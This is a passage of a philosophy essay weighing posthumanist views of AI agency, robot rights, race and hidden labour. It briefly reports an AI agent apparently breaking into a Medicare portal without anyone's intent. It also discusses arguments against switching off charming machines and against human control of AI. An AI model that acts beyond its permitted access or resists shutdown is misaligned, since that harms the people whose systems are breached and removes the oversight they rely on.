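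News reports about AI often invite this criticism. KBC calls the software that entered the Medicare portal a "rogue" agent, which implies that it disobeyed. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who describes the Hugging Face break-in differently. She says Hugging Face found "someone using bots to exploit security vulnerabilities". Her description puts a person in charge and treats the agents as tools.

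However, people can credit a machine with agency and still blame its owner. For weeks, Australians talked about a rogue agent while demanding an apology from OpenAI. Information Age ran the headline *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Taking Gebru's words literally could also mislead an investigator. Nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target, but the investigator would look for a person who gave the order and might miss the training that made the behaviour likely.

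Hornborg's criticism is more convincing about profit than about blame. Guattari's account of what keeps machines going includes workers as well as factories and plans, but a list of participants does not show who gains at whose expense. Such a list can include both the network's owner and a worker who can barely live on her wages.

Herbrechter makes a similar complaint from within critical posthumanism. He says theorists celebrated hybrids and broken boundaries in the 1980s and 1990s, just as companies were discovering that new identities meant new markets. He thinks posthumanists often fail to see that they are still supplying capitalism with ideas. He also thinks the danger of AI comes from the "people, corporations and institutions" that want machines to come alive, and denies that machines want this themselves. So a posthumanist can accept most of what Hornborg says about power and profit.

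### Standing that comes from relationships

If machines share in agency, they might also deserve moral consideration. The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that people have approached this question the wrong way.

1. People usually decide first which property earns a being moral consideration, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and then check whether the being has it.
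2. They disagree about which property matters, and they cannot observe consciousness directly in anyone but themselves.
3. The choice of property is also an exercise of power. When men made reason the test, they found that women and slaves fell short.
4. People should therefore start from how they encounter and live with other beings. Moral standing grows out of these relationships and does not wait for proof of an inner life.

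Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that seeing another person's face places me under an obligation before I have decided what sort of being I am facing. Coeckelbergh puts more emphasis on the social practices through which a community comes to treat some beings as morally important.

Pasandi and Pasandi, who would grade obligations by the depth of a relationship, restate the argument for chatbots. They say we can infer an inner life in animals from shared ancestry and similar nervous systems, but that this kind of inference fails completely for machines. The claim about machines is too strong. Pasandi and Pasandi cite researchers who checked AI systems against signs of consciousness drawn from several scientific theories. The researchers concluded that no system then available met the criteria but that future ones might. Pasandi and Pasandi answer that such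 a test cannot give a verdict until somebody knows which theory is right. The test still provides some useful evidence, even though that evidence is uncertain.

They also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, which found four features that make people more inclined to give an AI moral consideration:

- a physical body
- helpful behaviour
- making its own decisions
- expressing emotion

Pasandi and Pasandi take this as support, because it suggests people already judge machines by how they behave and relate to others. But a manufacturer can add all of these features. If moral standing comes from relationships, a company could give its product that standing by making it charming, and would then have a moral argument against anyone who wanted to switch it off.

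Pasandi and Pasandi also discuss a 2024 lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.ai, in which a family linked a fourteen-year-old's death to extended conversations with a chatbot. If the conversations did contribute to the death, the depth of the relationship was a reason to end it. Pasandi and Pasandi can say that a deep relationship gives the company duties to the user, which is surely right, but those duties don't give the chatbot any standing.

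The relational view also has trouble with beings that nobody cares about. An unpopular prisoner has as many rights as a popular one, and the usual explanation is that he can suffer, which is a property. Gunkel can answer that the ethical demand Levinas describes comes from strangers too. But he then has to explain why a prisoner makes this demand and a doll does not, which seems hard to do without mentioning what each is like.

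### The case against robot rights

In "Debunking Robot Rights", the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale reject the idea of robot rights on metaphysical, ethical and legal grounds. Van Dijk is the designer who compared a robot vacuum cleaner to a spy camera.

They argue on metaphysical grounds that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. The argument draws on enactivism and related theories, in which people have a stake in the world because they live in it as vulnerable bodies, whereas machines are things people use in living. Like posthumanists, they reject the idea of a detached, rational mind. But they disagree with posthumanists who go on to treat people and artefacts as equal participants, because this draws attention away from the people who have to live under digital surveillance and control.

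They think limiting machines is more urgent than giving them rights, because AI already harms people with little power. Birhane (2021) says in *Automating Ambiguity* that when algorithmic systems fail, people "at the margins of society pay the highest price", while the large companies and elite universities that build these systems benefit most.

The legal argument is that robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights. According to this argument, corporate rights have mostly strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters, and robot rights could likewise protect companies from having to answer for their products.

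The metaphysical argument depends on the premise that nothing matters to a machine, which is less certain for a robot that maintains itself than for current systems. A person could accept the ethical argument's ranking of priorities and still want some philosophers to think about machines that might one day suffer.

The legal argument is the most persuasive, and the Air Canada case illustrates it. If the chatbot had been a separate legal entity, Moffatt could have won and collected nothing, because a chatbot has no money. But legal personhood can also help victims. Moffatt could sue Air Canada only because the law treats the airline as a person. Whether personhood helps or harms victims depends on whether the legal person has assets and whether somebody can use it to avoid liability.

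### Moving beyond a humanity that some people never had

Gunkel's third step, about the power to choose the test, also raises a problem for posthumanism. Nandita Biswas Mellamphy (2021), in *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI*, quotes Aristotle's claim that the mind should rule the passions and people should rule animals. She explains that he used such hierarchies to justify slavery and the rule of men over women. Humanists later treated women, children, slaves and colonial subjects as less than fully human because they supposedly lacked reason. For Biswas Mellamphy, this is a reason to look beyond humanism, but some Black scholars draw a different conclusion.

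The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter argues that Europeans took one local model of the human, which she calls "Man", and presented it as the human in general. In the Renaissance, Man was the rational political subject, and Europeans defined him against Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans, whom they called irrational. From the nineteenth century, they defined him as the winner in natural selection and the market, and cast poor and Black people as the natural losers. Wynter wants an account of the human that is not limited to Man. By her reasoning, posthumanists who declare the end of the human risk repeating the original error, because they treat the end of Man as the end of humanity.

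Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, an American literary scholar, asks whose idea of humanity posthumanists are moving beyond. In much of the American South, most Black citizens could not vote in practice until 1965. Their children might reasonably wonder why theorists declared the idea of the human out of date so soon after their parents had won recognition as equals.

In *Becoming Human* (2020), Jackson goes further and argues that slaveholders recognised the humanity of the people they enslaved and reshaped it to suit their needs, rather than simply excluding Black people from humanity. American law, for example, treated an enslaved person as property in a sale and as a person in a criminal trial. This is a serious difficulty for posthumanists who expect blurred boundaries to set people free. Slaveholders profited from the kind of confused boundaries that Haraway took pleasure in, so who controls a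 boundary seems to matter more than how sharp it is.

### The workers behind helpful machines

In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), the American scholars Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora apply a related criticism to robots and AI. They argue that the free individual of liberal thought always needed enslaved people, servants and colonised workers to do the degrading work. Helpful machines are now supposed to take over this role, but this promise leaves the master's position intact and conceals the people who still do the work.

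One of their examples is Amazon Mechanical Turk. A business uploads a task such as labelling photographs, software passes it to people who may earn a few cents for each one, and the results come back as if a computer had produced them. Amazon called this "artificial artificial intelligence". The service is named after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

The point about the master's position applies directly to Bryson, who wanted people to think of robots as servants they own. She could answer that a dishwasher also takes over a servant's work and wrongs nobody, which seems a good answer where the machine is concerned. The point about hidden workers is harder to dismiss, because those workers are real people who are underpaid. A buyer who believes the machine did everything has no reason to ask about their wages.

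### How Braidotti and Ferrando answer

Braidotti opens *The Posthuman* by observing that not everyone can say with certainty that they have always been human. Herbrechter explains that Braidotti speaks from the position of people whom humanists silenced. Someone who has never counted as fully human may already be posthuman, in a political sense unrelated to technology. Braidotti also refuses to treat humanity as a single group, and during the Covid-19 pandemic she published an article titled "'We' Are In This Together, But We Are Not One and the Same".

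This answers the charge that she ignores race and empire. It is less help to a person who has been refused a visa or a vote. That person needs the rights that humanists promised and gains little from hearing that they are already posthuman. Braidotti supports equality and could say that this person should claim those rights while criticising the idea of the human behind them. That is reasonable, but it means posthumanists still need some of humanism's legal tools.

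Ferrando answers that "human" has never named one fixed thing. She treats being human as a process, stresses how varied human lives are, and wants posthumanists to learn from people whom others have dehumanised. She applies this principle when she asks which humans stand to lose their supremacy to machines. Her position would be easier to judge if she said how dehumanised people would share in decisions. For example, seats on the oversight body she wants for superintelligence could easily go to the few countries and companies that build the machines.

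Biswas Mellamphy observes that critical posthumanists keep some human oversight of AI. She counts this as a remnant of human-centredness, but Wynter's readers may find it reassuring. The alternative she describes, which she calls speculative posthumanism, would put nonhuman reasoning first and eventually phase out human control. That might leave a person in Moffatt's position with nobody to complain to. She cites Roden, although he does not recommend that people hand over control.

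### How far each criticism reaches

The criticisms about blame and hidden profit mainly affect the partner and participant views, because only people who hold these views credit present machines with agency or cognition of their own. Ferrando is already suspicious of the human intentions behind AI, and van Dijk already asks which company a household robot works for. The Medicare break-in is still difficult for people who see machines as tools, because the tool did something nobody intended. For Roden, the problem arises only in the future, when a disconnected machine might have no owner left to sue.

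The case against robot rights has the same main targets. It applies less to Hayles than to the defenders of kinship with machines, but it still applies to her, because she wants people to be guardians of technical cognizers as well as living ones.

The criticism from Wynter and Jackson applies to every posthumanist position, because each relies on some idea of the human that it revises or leaves behind. It applies even to Roden, who defines the "wide human" without mentioning reason or any other essence. By his test, an enslaved worker on a plantation belonged to the wide human for the same reason as the plough, because both had a role in the network. Roden can reply that he is describing membership, not moral worth, but his question of whether posthumans would be good for us still depends on who "us" includes. The tool view has a similar gap, because anyone who calls machines extensions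 of human bodies has to say whose bodies they extend.

Hidden labour is also a problem for all of them, but they could easily begin to address it. Whenever they list what a machine depends on, they could include the people who label its data and mine its metals, and say what those people earn.
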